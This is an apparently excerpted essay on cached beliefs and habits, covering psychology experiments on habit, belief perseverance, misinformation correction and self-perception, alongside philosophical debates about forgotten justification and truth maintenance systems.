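With α = 0.1, an action that starts at 0.5 reaches about 0.94 after 20 repetitions in a row. The formula doesn't include reward. A separate planning process chooses the action at first, and habit takes over as repetitions accumulate.

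A habit is a kind of cache that stores what the agent did, not how well it turned out. It preserves the result of careful thought if the agent originally chose the action that way, but a habit that began by accident or under orders has no reasoning behind it.

The two theories suggest different ways to weaken a habit. If habits depend on stored values, learning that an outcome has become worse should be enough. If they depend on repetition, the person has to practise doing something else. An experiment could compare people who repeat an action equally often for large or small rewards. The stored-value theory predicts a stronger habit with large rewards, while the repetition theory predicts no difference.

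*Habits without Values* drew its evidence from computer simulations (The Brown Daily Herald, *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). The simulations show that repetition could produce familiar findings about habits, but they don't establish that it does. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* adds evidence from several fields that a familiar context brings a response to mind directly, whatever the person's current goals. This fits the repetition model, but it also fits the view that habits rely on stored values, because a stored value would be independent of current goals too.

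*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a study of simulated daily behaviour, notes that the same action may come from planning, habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

### Second thoughts about the two-step task

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare have questioned the main evidence for model-free choice in people. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they showed that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning.

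In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who plans with a wrong idea of the game can look partly model-free. For example, a player who believes that a symbol's position on the screen affects where it leads will make choices that fit neither standard pattern, and the usual analysis may classify them as a mixture of the two. They found signs that many participants did misunderstand the game.

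New participants then received a fuller explanation, with a story that gave a reason for every part of the game. In one version, players flew magic carpets to one of two mountains, and the wind sometimes blew them to the wrong one. The new participants planned almost all the time and showed little or no simple model-free influence.

The result weakens the claim that people constantly mix stored values with planning, but it doesn't show that they never use stored values. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) let people play a related game before telling them how it worked. Most began with model-free choices, and only a minority learned to plan from experience. Planning increased strongly once the researchers explained the game's structure. People may therefore rely on stored values mainly when they don't know how their actions lead to rewards, which is common outside the laboratory.

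### Moral rules

Fiery Cushman (2013) used the same distinction to explain a puzzle about moral judgment. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though the number of deaths is the same. Cushman proposed that planning assigns value to the outcome, while model-free learning assigns a negative value to the act of pushing someone, because people have seen or experienced what usually follows.

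He and his colleagues had already run something like a devaluation test on humans. They asked people to pretend to commit violent acts, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. People showed stronger physical signs of stress than when they watched someone else do it, although they knew nobody would get hurt. If they had judged the act only by its outcome, they should have been calm.

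Alisabeth Ayars argued in 2016 that a negative stored value isn't enough to explain a moral judgment. People learn to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot stove, without thinking them wrong. She also pointed out that little evidence supported a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments about the same case. Cushman's account may therefore explain why pushing the man feels bad without explaining why people believe that nobody should do it.

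### Human values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, extends the idea to everything people care about. Suppose a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and enjoys it. The reward strengthens whatever brain processes led to the juice, and these become more active when the baby sees a pouch again. As the child learns how the world works, the same processes start to favour plans that lead to juice, such as asking a parent to buy some. Pope and Turner call such a set of processes a shard. They picture adult values as many shards that formed in different contexts and compete to influence decisions.

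A shard is a tendency, formed by past rewards, to seek certain things in certain contexts. It differs from a stored number because it can affect new plans. For example, a child who wants juice can plan how to get it in a house they have never visited.

The main criticism of shard theory is that it isn't precise enough to test. It doesn't specify how to identify a shard in a brain, how many shards a person has, or how strongly each will affect a given decision, so some combination of shards could explain almost any behaviour.

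Critics also point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems surprising if people acquire their values from their own history of rewards. A defender of shard theory can reply that genes affect how people learn. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably doesn't contain any mathematics. That reply is reasonable, but it means heritability can't settle whether values are learned or inborn, since either kind could run in families.

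## Beliefs kept after their grounds are forgotten

Many beliefs, unlike some habits, began with reasoning that the people who hold them can no longer recall. Someone may be sure of a cached conclusion, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that a cousin is bad with money, without remembering its grounds. If people were entitled only to beliefs they could still defend from memory, they would have to give up much of what they think they know.

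### Harman on lost justifications

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two theories of how people should revise their beliefs. According to the foundations theory, people should keep track of their original justification for each belief and drop any belief that lacks an adequate one. According to the coherence theory, which Harman defended, they should drop a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it are no good. Merely forgetting the reasons is not enough. In a review of the book, the philosopher Richard Feldman (1989) set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

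1. People generally can't remember the justifications for their beliefs.
2. They shouldn't try to, because they would clutter their minds with information they don't need.
3. The foundations theory therefore implies that people should abandon most of their beliefs.
4. That is implausible, so people should follow the coherence theory instead.

The second premise applies Harman's principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities." Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota explain in *In Defense of Clutter* (2022) that Harman also used the principle to deny that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. For example, "it is Tuesday" entails "it is Tuesday or the moon is made of cheese," which nobody needs to store. The premise is a good reason to keep few records of grounds, but some grounds are worth recording because they aren't trivial. If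 someone thinks they are allergic to penicillin, a doctor may want to know whether the reason was a skin test or a childhood rash.

In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) identified a pattern in which Harman argues that because one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, the other must be the rational one. Difficulty may excuse people for not using the harder method, but it doesn't show that the easier one leads to true beliefs, since never revising any belief would be easier still.

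Feldman objected to the third step, because people often acquire a new justification after losing the old one. He no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor. He contrasted this with a belief that it will be sunny next Sunday, when his family has planned a picnic. He thought this belief would be unjustified if he had no forecast to go on and no reason to trust his memory on the subject. Under Harman's rule he could keep it, since he doesn't believe his reasons were bad. The disagreement is therefore about beliefs like this one, which have neither remembered grounds nor a good track record to replace them.

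### When nobody can trace the bad source

Harman described a student, Karen, who receives aptitude test results showing little aptitude for history. She has had good grades in history, so she concludes that her course must have been easy. Days later, she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. She should give up her new belief about her aptitude, and also her belief about the course if she sees that it came from the scores. If she has forgotten the connection, Harman's rule allows her to keep believing that the course was easy. Similarly, an agent that used a wrong square root of 9 to calculate the square root of 36 can correct the first answer but keep the second if it has forgotten how it got it.

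The case is harder when someone learns that a source was bad but can't tell which beliefs came from it. Suppose a man has 100 beliefs about the history of his town. He thinks roughly ten of them came from a guide, though he can't remember which, and he then hears that the guide used to invent stories. Under the foundations theory, he should drop every belief whose justification he can't recall, which may be nearly all of them. Harman's rule seems to let him keep all 100, because there is no particular belief whose reasons he thinks were bad.

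Suppose 95% of what he learned elsewhere is true, but only half of the guide's stories are. The chance that any one of his beliefs is true is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

He should be slightly less confident in each of them and check the ones that matter. If 60 of the beliefs came from the guide, the chance falls to 0.68, and he should be much less confident.

Harman thought that belief is mostly all-or-nothing, because a person who updated probabilities properly would need to store far too many of them. Under his rule, a person therefore can't become slightly less confident in a belief. As the share of beliefs that came from the guide grows, the man keeps all 100 until he thinks the reasons for each were probably bad, then drops them all at once. The rule works much better when people can identify which beliefs came from the bad source.

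### Does memory preserve justification?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief with forgotten grounds is justified. In 1999 Alvin Goldman used such beliefs to argue against internalism, the view that a belief's justification depends only on what is in the person's mind. In his example, Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. A year later she still believes broccoli has these benefits but has forgotten where she read about them. Her belief seems justified, although the article no longer plays any part in her thinking.

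A lecture handout from Harvard University (2025) lists several internalist replies. Sally may have a vivid recollection and a feeling of confidence. She may easily think of other evidence for the belief, or she may believe that her memory is generally reliable. Goldman answered that these replies are insufficient. If Sally had read about broccoli in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten the source, she might have the same confidence and the same trust in her memory, so the internalist would have to call that belief justified too. In 2001 Feldman and Earl Conee accepted this consequence, saying that the tabloid reader has a justified belief but lacks knowledge.

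Part of the disagreement is about whether to assess Sally's present thinking or the way she got the belief. A computer's cache can work perfectly and still return an answer that was wrong when the program saved it. In the same way, Sally may be sensible to trust her memory even though the belief came from a bad source.

Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) starts from Descartes's remark that in a long deduction we remember only that we checked the earlier links. Someone who reaches line 40 of a proof relies on line 3 without going back to it. In Burge's view, memory preserves the earlier conclusion along with its justification, so the reasoner doesn't need "my memory is reliable" as an extra premise. If that premise were needed, every long proof would rest partly on an observation about the reasoner's own mind.

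David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith objected that people partly reconstruct what they remember, which brings an empirical element into every inference. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) defends Burge but accepts that his view needs an account of how the mind preserves a belief's content. Without one, a person might keep the justification for one claim but later remember a slightly different claim.

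Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, defines preservationism as the thesis that a justified belief retained in memory stays justified unless something counts against it. He separates this from the thesis that memory never generates justification. Preservationism alone explains why the newspaper reader's belief stays justified. Explaining why the tabloid reader's belief stays unjustified also requires the second thesis, which implies that storing a badly formed belief cannot make it justified.

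Doxastic conservatism conflicts with that second thesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, this view holds that believing a proposition gives someone some justification for it. But then a person who adopted a belief through wishful thinking would gain some justification for it just by adopting it.

A belief plausibly gains support by surviving for years without causing trouble, but only if a mistake would probably have caused some. Someone who wrongly thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia would probably have learned otherwise from a map or news report, whereas Sally could be wrong about broccoli for decades without noticing.

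### Systems that store their grounds

A computer program can save the grounds with each conclusion. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", later calling it "reason maintenance", which records the justifications for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the justifications change. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified version. Each saved reason lists beliefs that the program must hold (which are "in"), beliefs that it must not hold (which are "out"), and the conclusion it should draw when both conditions are met.

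Suppose the woman who liked Rosa's restaurant had such a system. It stores three statements:

- M: the chef who cooked my meals is good.
- L: that chef has left.
- G: Rosa's is good.

Her meals give her an unconditional reason for M. Her reason for G is that M is in and L is out. At first she has no reason for L. When she reads in the paper that the chef has left, she adds one, and the system updates the rest.

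| Statement | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| M: the chef is good | In | In |
| L: the chef has left | Out | In |
| G: Rosa's is good | In | Out |

The system follows the link between the news and her opinion of the restaurant, so she doesn't have to make the connection herself. If the newspaper then retracts the story, she can remove the reason for L, and G comes back in without her having to judge the food again. If she had enjoyed a meal there after the chef left, that meal would give G a second reason, and G would stay in.

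The system also rejects circular support. If her only reason for thinking Rosa's is good were its popularity, and her only reason for thinking it popular were that it's good, both beliefs would be out. But the system can't supply a condition she omitted. If her reason for G doesn't include L, her opinion of Rosa's won't change when the chef leaves, just as it didn't before.

Keeping beliefs up to date also takes computation. According to Doyle, if the reasons only require certain beliefs to be in, the time an update takes grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some reasons also require beliefs to be out, as with L, the time can grow exponentially, partly because the reasons may not determine a single answer. For example, if a program should hold A unless it holds B, and hold B unless it holds A, it has to choose one.

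Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system for comparing many sets of assumptions, with one part that draws inferences and another that records them. DeCoste (1991) explains that the system caches the smallest sets of assumptions that imply each belief, which together make up the belief's label. To check whether a belief holds under new assumptions, the system looks for one of those sets among them instead of repeating the inference.

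Labels can become very large. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten conditions, and each condition has its own pair of assumptions, either of which is enough to establish it. The label then lists 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest sets of assumptions that imply the conclusion. With 20 conditions, it lists more than a million.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that keeping track of sources is not worth the effort, because the justification for a belief rarely fails. He preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant an agent should be to give them up. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had never compared how much computation the two methods need. Even if the ranking never changes, using it takes exponential time in the worst case, and a ranking that captured the same information as the reasons would need updating about as often as they do. Doyle's reply concerns computer programs, and he accepted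 that his system matches human behaviour poorly, so he did not show that people could keep track of their reasons this way.

Doyle also showed how a system could follow Harman's rule. When it first adopts a belief, it saves a general reason to keep that belief unless someone has directly challenged it. A program could therefore save detailed grounds for a few important beliefs and use this general reason for the rest. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, but the proof doesn't settle which theory suits an agent that has already lost its records.

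### After the evidence turns out to be false

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes two experiments on what people do when they learn that the grounds of a belief were false. The participants were 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. They tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then received false scores. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, the researchers told a third of them that they had got 10 out of 25 right, another third 17, and the rest 24.

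Ross and his co-authors then explained that they had assigned the scores at random. Even so, participants who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than those who had received low ones. In the second experiment, observers watched the participants receive their scores and heard the same explanation. They also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability.

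Harman took such experiments as evidence that people don't keep track of which beliefs depend on which, and so can't tell when new evidence undermines a belief. But these participants had received the false scores only recently, so they are unlikely to have forgotten them. David Godden argues in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) that keeping the belief is irrational even under the coherence theory, because the participants learned that their grounds were bad. People who didn't realize that their belief came from the score might escape this criticism, but that would only excuse their mistake, not make perseverance a good policy.

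The participants may also have found new support for their beliefs. A student who hears that she got 24 out of 25 may remember that friends often confide in her. That memory is accurate, and she keeps it after learning that the score was false. A truth maintenance system with perfect records would keep her belief too, since it now has a second reason. But this evidence is one-sided, because if her score had been 10, she might have remembered the times she misjudged people instead.

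Some participants received a fuller explanation, which described how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and this generally removed their false beliefs about themselves. This fits the idea of new support, because the explanation gave people a reason to distrust the memories that the score had prompted. But it may instead have encouraged them to try harder to ignore the score.

Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested the role of explanation more directly in 1980. Some participants read two case studies suggesting that people who like taking risks make better firefighters, and others read two suggesting the opposite. Some of the participants also explained the relationship in writing. The researchers then told participants that the cases were invented. Many still believed in the relationship, and the results suggested that explaining it helped the belief survive. If the only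 problem were a missing record of the grounds, explaining the belief should have made little difference.

### Corrections that don't fully work

Psychologists have found a similar effect with corrected news. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still referred to the paint or gas when asked questions such as what had caused the thick smoke, even if they remembered the correction. They did so less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson, to replace the one the correction had removed.

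In a 2020 analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections greatly reduced the influence of misinformation but didn't quite eliminate it. Not all the remaining influence is irrational, because some people may have good reason to doubt a correction.

In a 2022 review, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues described two main explanations for why misinformation can keep influencing people after it has been corrected. People may fail to fit the correction into their understanding of what happened, or they may recall the misinformation without recalling the correction. The second explanation resembles a program that marks a cache entry as invalid but sometimes reads the entry without reading the mark.

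People can also forget a correction altogether. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reported in 2023 that beliefs drift back towards the misinformation some time after a correction, and that forgetting the correction strongly predicts this drift. Philosophers call the corresponding puzzle forgotten defeat, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists separately from forgotten evidence. Suppose Sally learns that the broccoli study was fraudulent, stubbornly keeps her belief, and later forgets about the fraud. She may then feel just as confident as someone who never heard of it. Under Harman's rule, she no longer has to drop the belief, because she no longer thinks her reasons were bad. But it is strange that forgetting the evidence against a belief can make the belief acceptable again.

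### Belief as closing a question

Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* discusses a reason to hold full beliefs instead of assigning a probability to everything. On this view, full beliefs simplify reasoning by letting people ignore small chances of error.

Suppose a woman's travel plan depends on ten facts, such as when her train leaves and whether her passport is valid, and she is 99% sure of each. A plan that covered every way these could turn out would have to consider 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If she treats all ten as true, she has to consider only one. But if the ten facts are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. She may be right to ignore the 10% chance that at least one is false if she is going on a day trip, but not if she is travelling to have an operation.

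She therefore needs a way to decide when to treat a fact as settled. Some philosophers suggest that people temporarily raise its probability to 1 and adjust their other probabilities to fit. Staffel notes that these adjustments are notoriously complicated, even though full belief was supposed to simplify reasoning. In *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, Kinney agrees that in Staffel's model this procedure requires as much computation as exact updating, and he proposes a different procedure.

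Palmira's *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* examines Alexander Dinges's objection that probabilities may also simplify reasoning. For example, someone could store "90% likely" as the answer to a hard question and use that number without repeating the calculation. Caching saves the work of producing the answer again, but full belief also saves the work of allowing for uncertainty each time the answer is used.

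Closing a question helps only if it usually stays closed. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast, checks the dial, leaves the house, and then keeps going back to look. Each look might add a little evidence, so it isn't obvious what is wrong with the next one. According to the summary in *slightly rising declaratives*, Friedman answers that checking opens an inquiry, which involves suspending judgment. On this view, a person who already knows that the stove is off shouldn't suspend judgment about it, even if looking again would improve their evidence.

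The value of another look also falls quickly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the stove is on, and a glance at the dial fails to reveal this 1 time in 100. After one reassuring glance, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. A second glance is worth far less than the first under the earlier rule for when to check. If the dial is broken, a second glance is useless because the dial will show the same wrong reading. Holding a hand near the burner would be a better check.

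Other philosophers think people can reasonably check what they already know. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard argues that double-checking can make someone more certain, better able to keep the belief when challenged, and more sensitive to errors. A surgeon may know which kidney to remove and still be right to look at the scan again. In *Inquiry*, Weatherson (2024) argues that people inquiring into a question sometimes have good reason to set aside something they know. For example, an accountant who knows a total may add the column again without relying on the first answer.

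People can also invite a correction without reopening the question. *Slightly rising declaratives* describes a parent who knows that his wife is awake and tells his daughters "Mom's up" with a slight rise in his voice. His daughters can easily correct him if he is wrong, even though he isn't asking whether she is awake.

Someone who has forgotten the grounds of a belief can't go over the old reasoning, so they need new evidence to reopen the question. The woman could eat at Rosa's again, which would be sensible before booking it for a wedding but hardly necessary if a friend only wanted somewhere to have lunch.

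## Conclusions taken from other people and from one's own past

People who have forgotten why they hold a belief may once have had good reasons for it. But people also store conclusions that they heard from someone else and never worked out for themselves. In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky uses the comparison with a cache mainly to criticize these secondhand conclusions.

### The chimney and the stock phrases

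Yudkowsky retold the chimney story from memory because he couldn't find it again. The man who demolished the chimney gives his account in Fine Homebuilding's *Brick by Brick* (2008), which he said had appeared in print some years before its online date. He ignored most of his neighbour's advice as dubious but accepted the suggestion to demolish the chimney from the bottom, and he "never reconsidered" it as he gained building experience. He broke away the base until a single stack of bricks held the chimney up, then hit the stack with a sledgehammer. The chimney dropped straight down twice. The third time, it tipped over, and he jumped clear. The rest of the chimney had caught on a beam, so he had to tear open his kitchen wall to free it.

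He knew more by then, but he hadn't used that knowledge to check the old advice, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate. He did worry about standing so close, though, and stepped back before swinging. After the first collapse, he thought the method might be less "sketchy" than he had feared. The early successes would have encouraged him just as much if he had invented the method himself, so we can't conclude from the story that borrowing the idea made him careless.

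Yudkowsky's other examples are stock phrases. Someone hears the word "death" and replies that death gives meaning to life, or hears "rationality" and replies that love isn't rational. In cache terms, the word is the key that retrieves the opinion. He also criticizes sceptics who say that factual evidence can't prove or disprove a religion. He points out that a mother who prays for her daughter to recover from cancer expects her prayer to affect the facts.

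Someone who uses a familiar phrase may still have thought about it. One reader of the essay defended the phrase about death as a central idea in continental philosophy. Another supported it by arguing that people with infinite lives could do everything, so no particular choice would matter much. That reader admitted that the argument was also familiar, so being able to give it doesn't prove fresh thinking.

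### Do people examine borrowed ideas less?

Yudkowsky suspected that people examine an idea less carefully when it comes from someone else, because they assume the other person has already thought it through. He gave no experimental evidence for this, and later experiments on reasoning suggest the opposite.

Business Insider describes two experiments in which people solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, but one was their own. About half noticed. Of those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. Their share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62% and from 43% to 64%, respectively. People therefore seem to be stricter with a stranger's argument than with their own. Studies of advice similarly suggest that people tend to give other people's opinions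 too little weight compared with their own.

These results don't cover every kind of borrowing. The participants had an argument and instructions to judge it, whereas the neighbour offered only a conclusion, in conversation. People may examine a stranger's argument closely when asked to, yet absorb a passing remark without examining it. In a closer test, researchers would tell some people about a method, lead others to think of it themselves, and see months later which group checked the method before using it.

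### The poisoned-cache objection

One reader argued that the word "cache" doesn't fit Yudkowsky's examples. A computer caches a result after it has been computed, so a cached result may be out of date but is almost never wrong from the start. The man with the chimney had never worked out how to demolish one, and had stored a false answer he heard from a neighbour. The reader compared this to cache poisoning, an attack that plants a false entry in a computer's cache. For example, an attacker may trick a server into storing the wrong network address for a bank's website, and the server then sends customers to the attacker's site.

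The objection is right about where the error came from, but a cache can also store fetched results, as the router did with entries from its table. A web browser can keep a perfect copy of a page that was already full of mistakes. Similarly, the man accurately remembered what his neighbour had told him, but the neighbour was wrong. "Poisoned" also suggests an attacker, and the neighbour may well have believed his own advice.

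Checking the age of a stored belief helps catch one that has become outdated, but a belief that was false from the start needs to be checked before it is stored. Another reader concluded that if most false stored beliefs were never true, people might do better to ignore most of what they hear than to keep rethinking what they have stored. They would then also miss true and useful claims.

Suppose a true belief is worth 1 unit to its holder, a false one costs L units, and a claim has probability p of being true. Storing the claim is better than ignoring it when

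p > L/(1 + L).

If L is 1, a claim that is more likely true than false is worth storing. If L is 10, the claim must be at least 91% likely to be true. A tip about knocking down a chimney should therefore meet a much higher standard than a tip about a good film.

### Does trust in testimony answer it?

Philosophers use the term "testimony" for what we learn by taking other people's word. In the same paper where he defended trust in memory, Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. David Hume had held that such trust depends on our experience of how often reports of a given kind turn out to be true.

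Either view partly answers the objection. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis hasn't reasoned from the test results, but the doctor has, and the patient has grounds for trusting the doctor. But neither view supports the man with the chimney. He had already found most of his neighbour's advice dubious, so by Burge's standard he had a reason to doubt it, and by Hume's the neighbour had a poor record.

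Long chains of testimony are harder to assess. Yudkowsky complains that people who want to think critically repeat conclusions that no critical thinker produced. If each person in a chain trusts the one before, a hundred people can hold a belief that nobody has examined. The number of believers is then almost no evidence that the belief is true.

### Why people have to borrow

Yudkowsky also defends borrowing conclusions. Someone who grew up alone in the woods could not work out the knowledge of a single hunter-gatherer tribe in one lifetime, let alone that of a literate civilization. One reader thought he had missed the obvious conclusion that people who can do so little reasoning of their own should pay close attention to ideas that have held up over time, even when they can't see the reasons for them. Yudkowsky replied that old wisdom had to come from somewhere, and that people sometimes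 need better ideas than their ancestors left them.

Another reader added that an idea's survival can be evidence for it. People may adopt a practice for bad reasons and keep it because it works. Someone who reviews the original reasons will find them weak and may discard a good practice, because the evidence for it came later. But the reader also warned that some ideas survive without helping the people who hold them.

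The long survival of a belief, whether in a community or in one person's mind, is evidence for it only if a mistake would probably have shown up. Suppose a village soaks a bitter root for two days before cooking it, and families who skip the soaking fall ill. The village may have the wrong explanation for the practice, but its survival is a good reason to go on soaking the root. "Death gives meaning to life" has also survived for a long time, but people who were wrong about it wouldn't fall ill or notice any other problem.

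### Sharing the work of rechecking

The reader who wanted 100 people to recheck ten conclusions each was trying to divide the work, so that each person would make only ten checks and read about ten corrections.

The proposal assumes that no two people check the same conclusion. If people chose their ten at random from a shared list of 1,000, the chance that all 100 would miss a given conclusion would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They would check about 634 conclusions and find about six of the ten errors. A list of who is checking what would prevent this duplication.

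Mistakes by the checkers are more serious. Suppose ten of the 1,000 conclusions are wrong and each check has a 2% chance of giving the wrong verdict. On average, the group will find 9.8 of the real errors, but it will also report 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 errors that don't exist, so about two thirds of its corrections will be wrong. Someone else can then recheck the 30 or so reported conclusions, which leaves about ten corrections, nearly all genuine, for 3% more work.

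That second round helps only if the new checker's mistakes are independent of the first one's. If 100 people look up the answer in the same encyclopedia, they will all repeat its errors, and so will anyone who uses it for a second round. People who share a teacher, training or an unstated assumption can also make the same mistakes without looking anything up.

The members also have to believe the corrections. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, reports that many people who received a sound argument against their answer changed to the correct one. This is a reason to send the argument along with the correction. However, the tasks had answers that an argument could show to be right, and a group may never agree on how to correct a conclusion like "love isn't rational."

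### One's past self as a source

In *Cached Selves* (2009), Salamon and Rayhawk applied a similar worry to people's own past words and actions. In their account, the brain uses memories of what a person has said and done to form a picture of what that person is like, and this picture then guides later beliefs and choices. This happens even when the person had no good reason for what they originally said.

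Suppose a woman insincerely praises a friend's poems because she doesn't want to hurt him. Months later she remembers the praise but not her motive, and she concludes that she liked the poems. She cached the remark without her reason for making it, so she now treats it as honest testimony about her own taste.

Salamon and Rayhawk based their account partly on a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who paid people to tell others that a tedious task had been interesting. People who received $20 still thought it was boring, but people who received $1 were more likely to say later that it had been interesting. According to self-perception theory, they remembered praising the task, saw that a dollar was too little to explain the praise, and inferred that they must have enjoyed it. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having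 lied for so little, rather than inferring it from what they remembered saying.

In another study they describe, Jonathan Freedman told boys aged seven to nine not to play with an attractive robot, threatening some severely and others mildly. Later, a different researcher told the boys they could play with it. Most of the severely threatened boys did, while most of the mildly threatened boys left it alone. This suggests that past restraint can affect later actions as well as what people say they believe.

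### Foot in the door

In 1966, Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. Salamon and Rayhawk found this study the most unsettling. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post by a writer who went back to the original paper, gives the details.

In the first experiment, a caller contacted women in Palo Alto, California, about a survey on household soaps. Three days later, the caller asked the women whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

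| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey questions | 52.8% |
| Caller asked only whether they would answer | 33.3% |
| Heard about the survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

The first two groups include the roughly one-third of women who refused the small request, none of whom later agreed to the visit. Including them makes the comparison fairer, because a group of only those who had agreed once would contain a higher proportion of people who say yes to everything.

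The clear increase came from answering the questions. The second group, who only agreed to answer them, was 11 percentage points above the women who got no first call, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a study of about 156 people. If a promise were enough to change how people see themselves, agreeing should have had a clear effect too.

The second experiment, with 112 people, is more famous. Researchers asked some residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, and the subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked residents to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yards. Among those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% after the other small requests and below 20% among people who had received no first request. Even signing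 a petition about a different subject seemed to make people more likely to agree.

Salamon and Rayhawk write that nearly everyone agreed to the small requests, and a W. W. Norton textbook reports that "virtually all" residents agreed to the small sign. The Macmillan Learning writer could not find this in the 1966 paper, which reports only that agreement rates were similar in the four groups. The claim may be true, but shared rechecking can fail if someone checks the essay against the textbook, finds that they agree, and stops there.

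### What later studies found

Several reviews have confirmed that making a small request first tends to increase agreement to a larger one. They give less support to the idea that people's self-image explains the increase. If people learn about themselves from their actions, as self-perception theory holds, a more demanding first request should have a larger effect, because agreeing to it is stronger evidence of what they are like. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), which combined the results of many studies, did not find this pattern and judged the theory to be seriously flawed.

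Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, looked at what people do after a good or bad act. They combined 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, recalled or imagined something good. These people reliably did more good only in studies that made a small request and then a larger one for a helpful act, where the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. In studies that measured bad behaviour, people who had begun with something good behaved worse afterwards, by 0.25 standard deviations.

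A further 132 results, from 14,443 people, concerned bad first acts. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable sign that people went on behaving badly, as they should have if they simply acted in line with their past. In studies that measured good behaviour, people did more good than usual, as if to make up for the bad act. Salamon and Rayhawk's warning that "any random thing you say or do" can change your self-image in a lasting way is therefore much too broad. Consistency appears mainly when someone asks for help twice, so it may have as much to do with how people respond to requests as with how they see themselves.

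Researchers have also repeated a later version of the Festinger and Carlsmith experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenters tell some participants that writing it is their choice and instruct the others to write it. Both theories predict that opinions will change more when people have a choice, because people without one can explain their essay by the instructions. A 1983 study with only ten people in each group found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

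*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated that study with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Free choice made no significant difference, but people who wrote against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about a neutral subject. Willem Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this second result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

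The second result also has a simpler explanation. To write the essay, people had to think of arguments for the other side, and some of those arguments may have persuaded them. If so, they changed their minds without drawing any conclusion about what kind of people they were.

A 2021 note added to *Cached Selves* says that most priming studies probably failed to replicate, although its author had not looked into this in depth. The author still used many of the essay's remedies and found them helpful, but advised readers not to treat the studies as evidence for them. Experiments on commitment, a separate line of research, have had more mixed results. The effect of small requests has held up fairly well, the effect of free choice has not, and the self-image explanation remains doubtful.

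### Talking changes what people remember

What people say can influence their later beliefs in another way. In *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, Conlon (2024) asked people to list classes they had done well in and classes they had done badly in, and then to discuss three of them with a language model. Conlon chose at random whether the three would be all successes or all failures, and participants knew this.

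A week later, participants remembered 72.1% of the classes they had discussed and 45.9% of the others. They also estimated what share of the classes on their original list had been successes. Those who had talked about successes estimated 61.8% on average, 16.5 percentage points higher than those who had talked about failures. The conversations had made some classes easier to remember, and participants mostly didn't allow for this in their estimates.

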